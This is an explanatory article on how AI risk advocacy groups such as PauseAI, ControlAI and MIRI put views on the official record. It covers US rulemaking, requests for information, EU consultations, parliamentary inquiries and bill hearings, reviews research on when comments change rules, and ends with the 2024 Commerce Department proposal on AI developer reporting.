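# Public comments and hearing testimony by AI risk activists

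## The ways a member of the public can put a view on AI on the official record

Public comments are written statements that people and organizations send to a government body that has asked for views on a policy. Testimony is a statement to a committee of legislators, either spoken at a hearing or filed in writing. Both usually go into a public file that officials, journalists and sometimes judges can read later. Governments have used these procedures for decades on subjects such as air pollution and drug safety, and now use them for artificial intelligence.

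AI risk activists are the volunteers and campaign nonprofits who press governments to prevent catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced AI. They work through five channels: US rulemaking, US requests for information, EU consultations and drafting groups, inquiries run by ministers or parliaments, and committee hearings on bills. All five work in much the same way, with government asking for the public's views and the responses going online. Their legal rules differ a great deal, and only in US rulemaking will a court enforce a duty to answer serious points in writing.

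### The groups

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, is mostly volunteers. It wants an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development until safety and governance are in place. On PauseAI's *We want to hear from you* page, where the group collects people's worries about AI, it also names nearer goals such as independent safety testing before release. (Filling in that form puts nothing on an official record. It gives the group material to show policymakers.)

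The other groups that appear most often have paid staff. ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators and wants a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent most of its history on technical research before it began arguing for an international halt. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, organized the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, focuses more on measures a legislature might pass soon, such as safety and transparency duties for the largest developers. Encode, which started in 2020 as a volunteer group of students and later hired professionals, does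 the same. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, has pressed its federal government for an AI safety institute and binding rules on the riskiest systems.

The procedure a group can use depends on what it asks for. An agency can act on a request for safety reporting if a statute gives it power over the subject, but no agency can grant a worldwide halt. A group that wants a halt has to find a forum where that question is open, or ask for something smaller.

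### US notice-and-comment rulemaking

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a US agency publishes a proposed binding rule, takes public comments and must answer the significant ones before it finalizes the rule. The agency starts the process, sometimes because Congress orders it to. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency surveys its area of responsibility and sets its own priorities, which accidents, lawsuits, presidential directives or petitions may influence. Anyone can petition, because the rulemaking section of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, now 5 U.S.C. § 553, requires each agency to let interested persons ask it to issue, amend or repeal a rule, though the agency can refuse.

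If an agency goes ahead with a proposed rule, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice states the agency's legal authority and either the proposed terms or a description of the issues. The agency also keeps a docket, the public file of the proposal, the comments and its responses, usually on Regulations.gov. Any person or organization may comment on any part of the proposal. The comment period is usually 30 to 60 days, though a complex rule may get 180 or more, and agencies generally have no legal obligation to consider late comments. White House staff review significant rules before the proposal and again before the final version. The agency publishes the final rule with a preamble in which it gives its reasons and responds to the major criticisms.

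According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency must base a final rule on the rulemaking record, which includes the comments, scientific data, expert opinion and other facts, and not on how many comments favored or opposed the rule. The office contrasts this process with a ballot initiative. A persuasive record can lead the agency to change or drop the rule. If the changes are major, the agency may publish a supplemental proposal.

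### The duty to respond, and how courts enforce it

Agencies' duty to respond to comments comes from the courts, not the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 553 requires agencies to consider "the relevant matter presented" and then publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. In *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, the legal scholar Ronald Levin (2025) traces how, from the late 1960s and 1970s on, courts took an agency's silence on a serious comment as a sign that it had not reasoned properly, which made the rule "arbitrary and capricious" and therefore unlawful.

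In 2015 the Supreme Court recast the duty as a step in the procedure itself, writing in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The sentence was an aside, and the Court gave no argument for it. The case was about whether an agency must take comments before it changes its interpretation of its own regulation. Levin still regards the duty as secure. Appeals courts have relied on the sentence without hedging, and four conservative justices relied on it in a later dissent.

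Most of the difficulty is in deciding which comments are "significant". A common test is whether the comment is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Courts have excused agencies from answering comments that were obscure, purely speculative, or buried in a long advocacy document. The exclusion for speculation is a risk for anyone writing about disasters that have not happened yet. Judges disagree even about ordinary cases. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same comment, from a land conservancy, on a tax rule about donated conservation easements. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2021 that the Treasury's answer was too cursory. The Sixth Circuit held in 2022 that no answer was needed, because the conservancy had raised a general concern without explaining how it applied to the provision at issue.

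A court can review a rule only after the agency has finished it, and only if someone sues. The court can then set aside an arbitrary rule and check whether the agency followed the comment procedure (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A win doesn't give commenters the policy they asked for, since the agency can often reissue much the same rule with a better explanation, but it can stop the rule for a good while. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air-pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had given no reasoned response to an industry objection that the plan might no longer be cost-effective now that it covered fewer states than proposed. The four dissenters replied that only one comment in a voluminous set had raised the point, and ambiguously at best.

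Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. A company facing compliance costs can do that easily, but a group arguing that a rule leaves humanity at greater risk may not be able to. If it can't, its comment could matter mainly as material for another plaintiff's lawsuit.

### When there is no comment period

Agencies can sometimes skip notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, grants and contracts, general statements of policy and rules of internal procedure. It also lets an agency skip prior comment for "good cause", when seeking it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency usually invites comments afterwards. A direct final rule, meant for routine matters, takes effect on a set date unless the agency receives adverse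 comments, in which case it must withdraw the rule.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules, or about 11 percent, as interim or direct final rules from January 2013 to January 2025, without first proposing them for comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) ties 55 of those rules to the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count that agencies skipped notice and comment for roughly 31 percent of the final rules they issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because GAO looked only at major rules. Agencies' legal arguments for skipping comment don't always succeed in court. In 2026 a federal district court in Washington vacated parts of an immigration-appeals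 rule that the Justice Department had issued without prior comment, and the government has appealed.

In November 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on November 19, the day it was published, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which also covers the rule's new license requirements for data centers. Some policy never reaches a docket. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the Trump administration had not publicly released its framework for AI models, which the article calls a de facto licensing system. That makes it hard for outsiders to propose changes to the framework.

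### US requests for information

A request for information (RFI) is a government call for views that proposes no rule. Any agency or White House office can issue one, and usually anyone may answer. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked which federal rules hold back AI. OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave people about a month to respond, warned that the government might post submissions in full, and stated that "OSTP will not respond to individual submissions." The office that issues an RFI also frames the question. Because OSTP asked about barriers to AI adoption, a group seeking stricter rules had to make its case indirectly, perhaps by citing the office's concession that AI's benefits could not come from complete deregulation.

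The rules for publishing and reusing comments vary by request. For its January 2026 request on the security of AI agents, NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, promised to post all relevant comments received by the deadline "without change or redaction". The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which sought comments on the White House's plan, required respondents to agree that officials could reuse their text without attribution.

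The duty from *Perez* doesn't cover any of this. It applies to comments that arrive during the comment period of a rulemaking, and the agency meets it by responding when it explains the final rule. An RFI has no proposed rule and doesn't lead directly to a final one, so there is no preamble in which to answer comments and ordinarily no rule for a judge to set aside. So if the agency later proposes a rule on the same subject, a group that answered the RFI should file its points again in the new docket.

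### EU consultations and drafting groups

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opens most EU consultations and runs them through an online portal called Have Your Say. People and organizations inside or outside the EU can contribute once they register. The Commission normally publishes their contributions, though an individual's name can be withheld. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult broadly, and its own guidelines call for a summary of the results, but neither gives contributors a right to an individual answer. The EU has no general equivalent of the American duty to respond to each significant comment.

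Drafting groups give participants a more direct role. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission's AI Office can invite model developers to help draw up codes of practice, with support from civil society organizations and independent experts. It did this for the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose AI models. Participants see successive drafts and can propose wording, but they have to apply for a place, and the chairs decide what goes into the next draft.

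### Ministerial and parliamentary inquiries

In Australia and the United Kingdom, government departments often publish a discussion paper and invite written submissions from anyone before settling on a law. Australia's industry department did this for AI between June 1 and August 4, 2023. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that the department received 510 submissions and published 447, withholding those whose senders wanted confidentiality. The department also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and eleven roundtables, three of them with ministers. In January 2024 it published an interim response that summarized the feedback and set out its plans.

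A parliamentary inquiry starts with a committee of legislators, which sets terms of reference, calls for written evidence and invites some of those who submitted it to testify. The committee chooses what to publish and then reports with recommendations. By convention the government replies to that report, within about two months in the British House of Commons. The reply goes to the committee, and people who sent submissions are not entitled to their own, but a point that the committee adopts as a recommendation does get an official answer. When a British government department runs a consultation, the courts expect it to consider the responses conscientiously, which is a weaker requirement than answering them.

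### Committee hearings on bills

At a bill hearing, legislators take testimony on a bill they may soon amend or vote on. The committee's chair generally decides whether and when to hold the hearing. Committees in the US Congress invite their witnesses, but many state legislatures let any member of the public register a position or speak, within time limits and sign-up rules that vary by state. They may give lead witnesses time to present the case for or against the bill, while others state only their name and position. People can often submit written testimony for the committee's record, whether or not they appear.

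Committees commonly publish agendas and video, and many also publish the written statements. Legislators do not have to answer a witness, orally or in writing, but a hearing gives the witness direct contact with people who will vote and can ask questions on the spot.

### How much say each channel offers

The International Association for Public Participation has a widely used scale for how much influence an authority gives the public. At the lowest level, "inform", the authority supplies balanced information. At "consult", it asks for feedback on analysis, alternatives or decisions. At "involve", it works with the public throughout, so that people's concerns shape the options. At "collaborate", the public is a partner in each part of the decision, including the choice of solution, and at "empower", the public makes the final decision.

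Aaronson and Moreno added two levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive", above "consult", and placed AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia at "acknowledge". Australia's placement looks debatable, because they credit its officials with linking public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert advisory group on AI guardrails. They withheld "responsive" because they saw no real change of policy.

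Most of the five channels rank as "consult" on the scale. An EU drafting group may reach "involve", and none comes near "empower". The scale measures the influence an authority chooses to offer and excludes what a court can compel, so US rulemaking ranks no higher than an RFI.

| Channel | Legal duty to answer | Openness | Stage of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notice-and-comment rulemaking | Yes, for significant comments; courts enforce it | Anyone may comment | Proposed rule, before the final one |
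| US request for information | None | Usually anyone | Usually before any proposal |
| EU consultation or drafting group | None to individual contributors | Consultations open to anyone; drafting groups by application | From early plans to draft text |
| Ministerial or parliamentary inquiry | None to individual contributors; by convention governments reply to committee reports | Anyone may write; officials or committees choose many of the speakers | Usually before a bill |
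| Committee hearing on a bill | None | By invitation in Congress; often open in US states | Bill text on the table, before the committee votes |

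## Choosing a proceeding: the evidence on when comments change a decision

A small group can answer only a few of the calls for comment that governments publish, because a serious submission can take an analyst weeks. Political scientists have spent about three decades studying which comments change US rules, and their results can help a group choose which calls to answer. Most of their data is about older subjects such as air pollution and banking, and nearly all of it comes from rulemaking, where researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final text. A request for information (RFI) usually doesn't produce both a draft and a final text, so any estimate of the odds that a comment on one will change a decision is mostly inference.

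### How researchers measure influence

The basic method is to compare a proposed rule with the final one and check whether the differences match what commenters asked for. Researchers first did this by hand. For *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro (2013) had two assistants read the preambles of final rules and record each issue commenters had raised and how the agency responded. They also recorded whether commenters wanted more regulation, less regulation or only clearer wording. Relying on preambles is a weakness because the agency writes them and decides how to describe the complaints against it.

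Software allows much larger samples. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) counted the words in phrases of ten or more words that appear in both a comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Phrases that long rarely recur by chance, so a high count suggests that the agency took up the commenter's language. But the count includes the preamble, where an agency may repeat an argument in order to reject it. They read the highest-scoring comments as a check and found that the agencies had engaged seriously with the arguments and had often changed the policy. In *Lobbying with Lawyers*, Libgober and Carpenter (2018) instead used share prices within the trading day to look for signs that banks had gained from commenting on Federal Reserve rules.

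The number of times an agency cites a group's comments is a poor measure of the group's influence, though groups often count it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) summarizes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping the policy they wanted.

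### Success and influence

A commenter succeeds when the final rule matches the request, but has influence only if the comment helped cause that result. To show influence, a researcher would need to know what the agency would have done without the comment, which nobody can observe. Devin Judge-Lord, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, makes this problem central to *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying coalitions in rulemaking.

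An agency can make the change a commenter asked for without being influenced by the comment. The agency and the commenter may both have copied from the same third document, as Carpenter and colleagues point out. White House reviewers may have demanded the change, or agency staff may have had second thoughts. Or the agency may have deliberately proposed more than it wanted so that it could give something up and look responsive, a tactic Shapiro calls "over-proposing".

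Comments can also influence a decision without changing the proposed text. If a group persuades an agency to keep a safety requirement that industry wanted removed, a method that detects only new wording will miss that influence. AI risk activists may often be in this position when an agency proposes something they support.

For *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used a language model to extract 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, from proposed rules in 29 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings. They then matched public comments to the obligations. The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5 percent of the rest. Much of that gap may exist because some rulemakings both attract more comments and change more. Within a single rulemaking, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high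 for the heavily discussed obligations. The margin of error for that ratio runs from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes 1, or no effect.

Most of the revisions changed obligations that no commenter in the sample had addressed. That finding probably understates how much comments matter. More than half of all EPA comments consist only of an attached file, the format many organizations use, but Fan and Yao recovered only a sample of 1,634 attachments, compared with 68,441 comments typed into the web form. Attachments outside the sample may have addressed some of these obligations in detail.

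### How often agencies make changes

Shapiro studied 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, which seven agencies had issued between 2008 and 2010. The rules drew an average of 1,126 comments, and the preambles discussed 708 separate issues. Agencies made a change on 42 percent of them, but the rate depended a good deal on the kind of request, as Shapiro found:

| Type of comment | Share on which the agency agreed |
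|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 54% |
| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
| Legal argument | 14% |

The rows overlap because a commenter can make an economic or legal argument for a substantive change. Agencies disagreed with 65 percent of requests from commenters who wanted stricter rules and 59 percent of requests from those who wanted looser ones. That small gap is encouraging for groups that want more regulation, although the figures don't measure how large the concessions were. Issues raised by one commenter fared the same as issues raised by several.

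Despite the low figure for legal arguments, agencies wrote their longest replies to legal points, probably because both sides were preparing for court. Carpenter and colleagues found that each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the commenter's words in the final rule. That finding may be compatible with the low figure, because a long reply in the preamble can repeat a commenter's language without changing the policy. A strong legal objection is still worth filing, but more to prepare for a lawsuit than to persuade the agency.

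Agencies also differ in how much they change their drafts. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compares 954 pairs of proposed and final rules from 2016 to 2026. About 32 percent of proposed obligations appeared in recognizable form in the final rule. The share was about 57 percent for the Treasury and 19 percent for the Interior Department. Removals outnumbered modifications by more than six to one, so Leahey argues that agencies filter their proposals more than they edit them.

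If that's right, commenters should ask for deletions rather than amendments. But Leahey's software matches sentence structure and can count a heavily rewritten requirement as removed. Fan and Yao, whose software compared overall text similarity, found that the EPA had dropped less than 2 percent of proposed obligations and left nearly half unchanged. They studied one agency over a different period, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make the filtering argument doubtful. The differences between agencies are more useful. Before committing weeks to a docket, a group can compare two or three of the agency's earlier proposals with the final rules.

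### Business advantage, money and expertise

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared what commenters wanted with how agencies changed their rules, including rules on transportation and labor. Business comments predicted the changes better than other comments did. Most of the rules were low-profile. Susan Webb Yackee's companion article, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), drew on the same data and covered 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups.

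Later work mostly agrees. Shapiro cites a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in which changes were four times as likely to favor business as other parties. Shapiro also cites a study that found little business advantage at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. But *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that public companies' comments carried disproportionate weight in the SEC's corporate governance rules.

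Business might do well because officials favor it, because it has money, or because it sends more useful comments. Carpenter and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organizations whose wealth they could look up.

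Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment. About 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one of the rules, compared with 0.2 percent of ordinary nonprofits. The nonprofits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, roughly eleven times the average for those that did not. Among companies that commented, richer ones had more of their language in the final rules, and most of that advantage was associated with more technical and legal content in their comments. Campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of it. Organizations with more members were no more successful.

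That suggests a group can make up for some of its lack of money with expertise, but the evidence is weaker for nonprofits than for companies. The link between wealth and success was less clear among nonprofits, and the analysis of why wealth helps covered only publicly traded companies. Adding jargon won't reproduce the effect, because technical terms are just a rough sign that the writer knows the subject.

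Occupy the SEC, a volunteer offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, was one of the five highest-scoring commenters. It pointed out that a proposed rule restricted banks' own investments but left a loophole for the investments of their top employees. The SEC extended the rule to employees, as the group had suggested. An AI risk group might look for a similar proposal, one whose aim the agency already supports but which has a gap that a specialist can find and fix in a few sentences.

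Officials' own accounts support the same conclusion. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe comments from individuals as mostly mass submissions with little new information. They say organized interests tended to send huge comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. A small group can't match that volume, so it should favor a docket where it knows something the agency doesn't, such as how often a particular safety test misses a dangerous capability.

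### Coalitions

In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), the political scientist Maraam Dwidar measured how much language final rules shared with comments that several organizations had signed together. Her sample covered nearly 350 rules that about 90 agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. She found that agencies favored recommendations from coalitions whose members were different kinds of organization. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she gave the example of a business such as Sony signing with an advocacy group such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Coalitions that crossed party lines, included businesses or had more money had no similar advantage.

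Dwidar's result on money seems to conflict with the Dodd-Frank study, but Carpenter and colleagues compared individual organizations in a single field, while Dwidar compared coalitions across most areas of policy and chose which rules to study by starting from the groups that commented. Diverse coalitions may form around proposals that were going to succeed anyway. An insurer is more likely to sign a letter asking for a modest reporting rule than one asking for a ban.

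Even so, the advice to seek diverse co-signers is reasonable. Ten AI safety nonprofits signing together would form a larger coalition, but hardly a more diverse one. A coalition of a nonprofit, a cybersecurity company and an engineers' association would be closer to what Dwidar measured. When choosing between dockets, a group should therefore ask which one matters enough to a different kind of organization that it would also sign.

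### The stage of the decision

An agency has done much of its work by the time it publishes a proposal. Shapiro describes an earlier study by William West in which only 16 of 42 rules changed significantly after the comment period, and it was unclear whether the comments had caused those changes. Libgober (2023) notes that firms and interest groups meet regulators extensively while a rule is in development. Those meetings leave few written records, so studies that compare texts can't measure their effect.

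*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker, describes the largest study of this question. They used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024, and matched about 395,000 individual answers to the questions the SEC had asked. Firms agreed with the SEC's draft 64 percent of the time, and retail investors (ordinary people who own shares) 39 percent. The letters came after the draft, so they can't have caused that gap. Earlier lobbying could explain it, or the SEC may have thought more like the firms.

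Once the researchers controlled for the question asked, firms were about 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average writer to agree with the draft. For provisions the SEC later adopted, the gap fell to about 1.2 points. Firms that had met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with the draft. Meetings accompanied 15 percent of firms' responses and about 1 percent of retail investors'.

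Retail investors did better when the SEC dropped a provision, with their views about 7 points more likely to match the outcome. Downing and his coauthors suggest that an agency under heavy criticism may find it easier to abandon a provision than to rewrite it, because rewriting carries legal risk. At the comment stage, a group with little access may therefore have a better chance of blocking a bad provision than of adding a good one. It is better to propose a new requirement earlier, through a petition or in reply to an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks questions before it drafts a rule. The federal government also publishes a list of planned rules, usually twice a year, which groups can use to find the right office and ask for a meeting.

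Activists have another chance to influence significant rules late in the process, when White House staff review them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that rules discussed at meetings with the reviewing staff were 29 percent more likely to change than others. About 65 percent of the participants represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups. People probably ask for meetings about the rules they think they can change, so the 29 percent figure isn't a reliable measure of a meeting's effect.

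### Attention and political alignment

A commenter probably has more influence on a rule that few people are watching, because agency staff are freer to act on a good technical point. Yackee found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence. Low-profile dockets also have less competition. Shapiro notes that thousands of regulations each year receive two comments or fewer.

Commenting on high-profile rules may still be worthwhile. Shapiro chose expensive, contested rules to test this, and agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues. He left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments because coding them would have taken too long, so the result may not extend to the rules that draw the most comments. Rules on the most capable AI models could easily be among them. Activists may find less crowded opportunities in the definitions for a reporting form or the rules for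 a single industry that uses AI.

Agencies also work to protect their proposals from outside pressure. Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist who once reviewed agency rules at the White House, calls this "procedural politicking". She told the Niskanen Center that she measured the length and readability of proposed rules. Proposals were longer and harder to read, and so harder to object to, when interest groups were watching closely and a court challenge was likely. Agencies can also choose whom to consult and when to act, and may shorten the process when they expect opposition. Potter's main case is the Food and Drug Administration's rule on calorie counts for restaurant menus. Staff who believed in the policy managed the procedure for about six years to protect it from opponents, including the pizza industry.

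A long, dense proposal with a short comment deadline may therefore mean that the agency has made up its mind and expects opposition. But the rule may just be complicated and have a statutory deadline, so the signal is weak unless the agency usually gives people more time. Agency staff who want a strict safety rule may also use this tactic against companies, which can help AI risk activists. In that case, an activist group's most useful contribution would be evidence that helps the staff defend the rule.

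A group should first find out what the agency wants to do, using public sources such as speeches by its leaders, the legal authority it cites and the questions in the notice. The group should also check which legislators might write in support. Judge-Lord found that coalitions succeeded more often when they enlisted more members of Congress, although legislators mostly sided with business-led coalitions. He found little evidence that mass comment campaigns directly increased a coalition's success.

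Comments from powerful legislators may not carry more weight than those from other members of Congress. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on SEC proposals from 2010 to 2022. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations, which have the weakness Love identified. The SEC is also an independent commission, and a cabinet department may well pay more attention to a committee chair.

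### Whether the result will bind anyone

The case for choosing a binding rule over guidance is more legal than statistical, because agencies have no enforceable duty to respond to comments on guidance. Chicago Booth's *Banking on Climate* describes a study by Rimmy Tomy and Kirill Skobelev of comments on draft climate guidance, in which most comments urging stronger action had no visible effect. The study covers a single case, and commenters who want an agency to go much further than its draft may have little effect on binding rules too.

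A comment can also be worth filing to support a rule that seems likely to pass. *How Public Participation Shapes Policy Outcomes in the Supreme Court* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes a project in which Judge-Lord and his students are tracing Supreme Court cases on agency policy from 1980 to 2024 back to the original dockets. Their preliminary results suggest that rules with a wider range of participants may survive court challenges more often. Until the full analysis is out, this justifies sending a short supporting comment but hardly spending a month on one.

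### An illustration: three invented proceedings

Suppose a nonprofit wants government to know more about serious AI failures. It has one policy analyst, one software engineer and six weeks. Three proceedings are open, all of them invented for this example:

- An energy regulator has published an advance notice about failures of AI systems that control power grids. It asks what companies should have to report and how quickly.
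- A Commerce Department bureau proposes to repeal a rule that makes developers of the largest models report their safety tests. The president promised the repeal during the campaign, and comments close in 30 days.
- A White House office has issued an RFI on national AI strategy.

| Condition | Grid failures | Repeal of test reports | National strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before a draft | Draft published | Before any policy |
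| Binding result | Likely, but later | Yes | No |
| Public attention | Low | Very high | High |
| Technical content | High | Moderate | Low |
| Likely coalition | Utilities and engineers | Other AI safety groups | Unclear |
| Political alignment | Regulator wants a rule | Hostile | Mixed |

The nonprofit should comment on the grid notice first, because the engineer can answer the regulator's questions in detail and a utility might co-sign. It should save some time to file its points again when the proposed rule appears.

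The repeal ranks second. The bureau is unlikely to change its decision, but a weak response to a good objection could help a plaintiff overturn the repeal. Someone with standing would have to be willing to sue, so the nonprofit should ask around before it starts writing. If nobody is willing, there is much less reason to write a long comment.

The strategy RFI ranks last and deserves a day or two of work, mostly adapting text the group already has. It would rank higher if the office's staff had asked to meet the group, because early contact is hard to get.

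This ranking compares only the odds of changing something, and the stakes may differ by much more. If the nonprofit thinks the repeal matters fifty times as much as the grid rule, and its chance of affecting the repeal is a tenth as high, then the repeal comment is worth five times as much. These estimates will be rough, but a group that skips the calculation could spend all six weeks on the grid rule because it expected to win there.

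## Writing a comment that an agency has to answer

Once a group has chosen a docket, it has to write a comment that agency staff can't dismiss as vague or off-topic. It helps to know that staff usually split up a long comment and send the pieces to different people.

### What happens to a comment inside an agency

*What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) follows a comment through the EPA and says that other agencies work in similar ways. A working group of specialists and lawyers drafts the rule, which takes two to three years for most major rules, and also handles the comments. Its members have probably heard the common arguments before the docket opens.

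At intake, staff check whether they can post the comment publicly, mainly by looking for confidential business information, and decide when to post it. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to verify a commenter's identity, as GAO notes. Staff or contractors then group form letters together. Some agencies post every copy, and at least one posts only a single example.

Staff then divide a long comment into parts, match each part to the section of the rule that would change if the agency agreed, and send it to whoever is responsible for that section. A 40-page comment might reach six people, none of whom reads all of it. Contractors often do the sorting on big rules, and they may not know the proposal as well as the working group does. According to Gehrke and Paz, they sometimes misunderstand a comment or attach part of it to the wrong section, especially if the writer hasn't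 labeled it clearly. Each argument should therefore have its own heading that names the provision, and it should make sense to someone who has read nothing else in the comment.

The specialist then decides whether the point is relevant, whether the agency has already considered it and whether the suggested change is workable. Meanwhile, the agency's lawyers look through the comments for signs that a commenter may sue. They later check that the draft responses are well reasoned.

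The EPA generally publishes its responses to comments in the preamble to the final rule and in a separate document in the docket. It groups the responses by theme and doesn't name commenters, but it often lists the code numbers of the comments each response covers. An organization that keeps its comment's number can often find the response by searching these documents for it.

When GAO surveyed 52 program offices at ten agencies, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. This is the agencies' own account, and "some" could mean very little. Gehrke and Paz say that the changes usually concern technical or legal details and that an agency rarely changes its basic approach.

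### What makes a comment substantive

A substantive comment gives facts, legal argument or specific text changes that bear on the decision. The courts' test for a "significant" comment is loose, but Gehrke and Paz report that in practice the EPA has mostly counted comments that are on topic and contain new data or specific, reasoned arguments for or against parts of the proposal. New data gets the most attention, because the working group can't have dealt with it already. If a comment gives no evidence or reasons, the agency can simply reply that it disagrees.

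If a rule applies to AI models above a certain size, a commenter could say that the threshold would miss a model that a developer trains in two stages. A specialist can check that claim, unlike the opinion that the threshold is too high. If the claim is true, the agency has to fix the rule or explain why it won't.

A commenter doesn't need to be a scientist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* lists sound reasoning, scientific evidence, and the rule's effect on the commenter as possible bases for a comment. For example, a software engineer who has run safety tests can describe how long they take and what they miss. Agency staff have a harder time using a comment from someone who is affected only in the same way as everyone else on Earth.

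### The 2024 proposal on reporting by AI developers

On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring companies to report regularly on the largest AI models and the computing clusters that can train them. President Biden had ordered the department to require such reports when he signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. BIS relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information to support the national defense.

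The BIS proposal would have required a US company to email the agency every quarter if it planned either of two activities in the next six months. One was a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS said all or virtually all models then in use fell below that number. The other was acquiring or building a cluster with fast links between its machines and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

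The questions had to cover the company's training activities, its security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous behavior. BIS could also have asked about other topics. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a total of about 5,000 hours a year.

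*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024) describes several of the comments. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting as such, but the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, did. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law and that BIS was using it outside an emergency.

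The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be able to request extra reports between the quarterly ones, because a rapid breakthrough could otherwise go unreported for months. It also proposed a voluntary channel for company staff and outsiders to report directly.

Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted the order's key safety and transparency requirements. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but left the statute behind it in place, so BIS could in principle have gone ahead with the rule.

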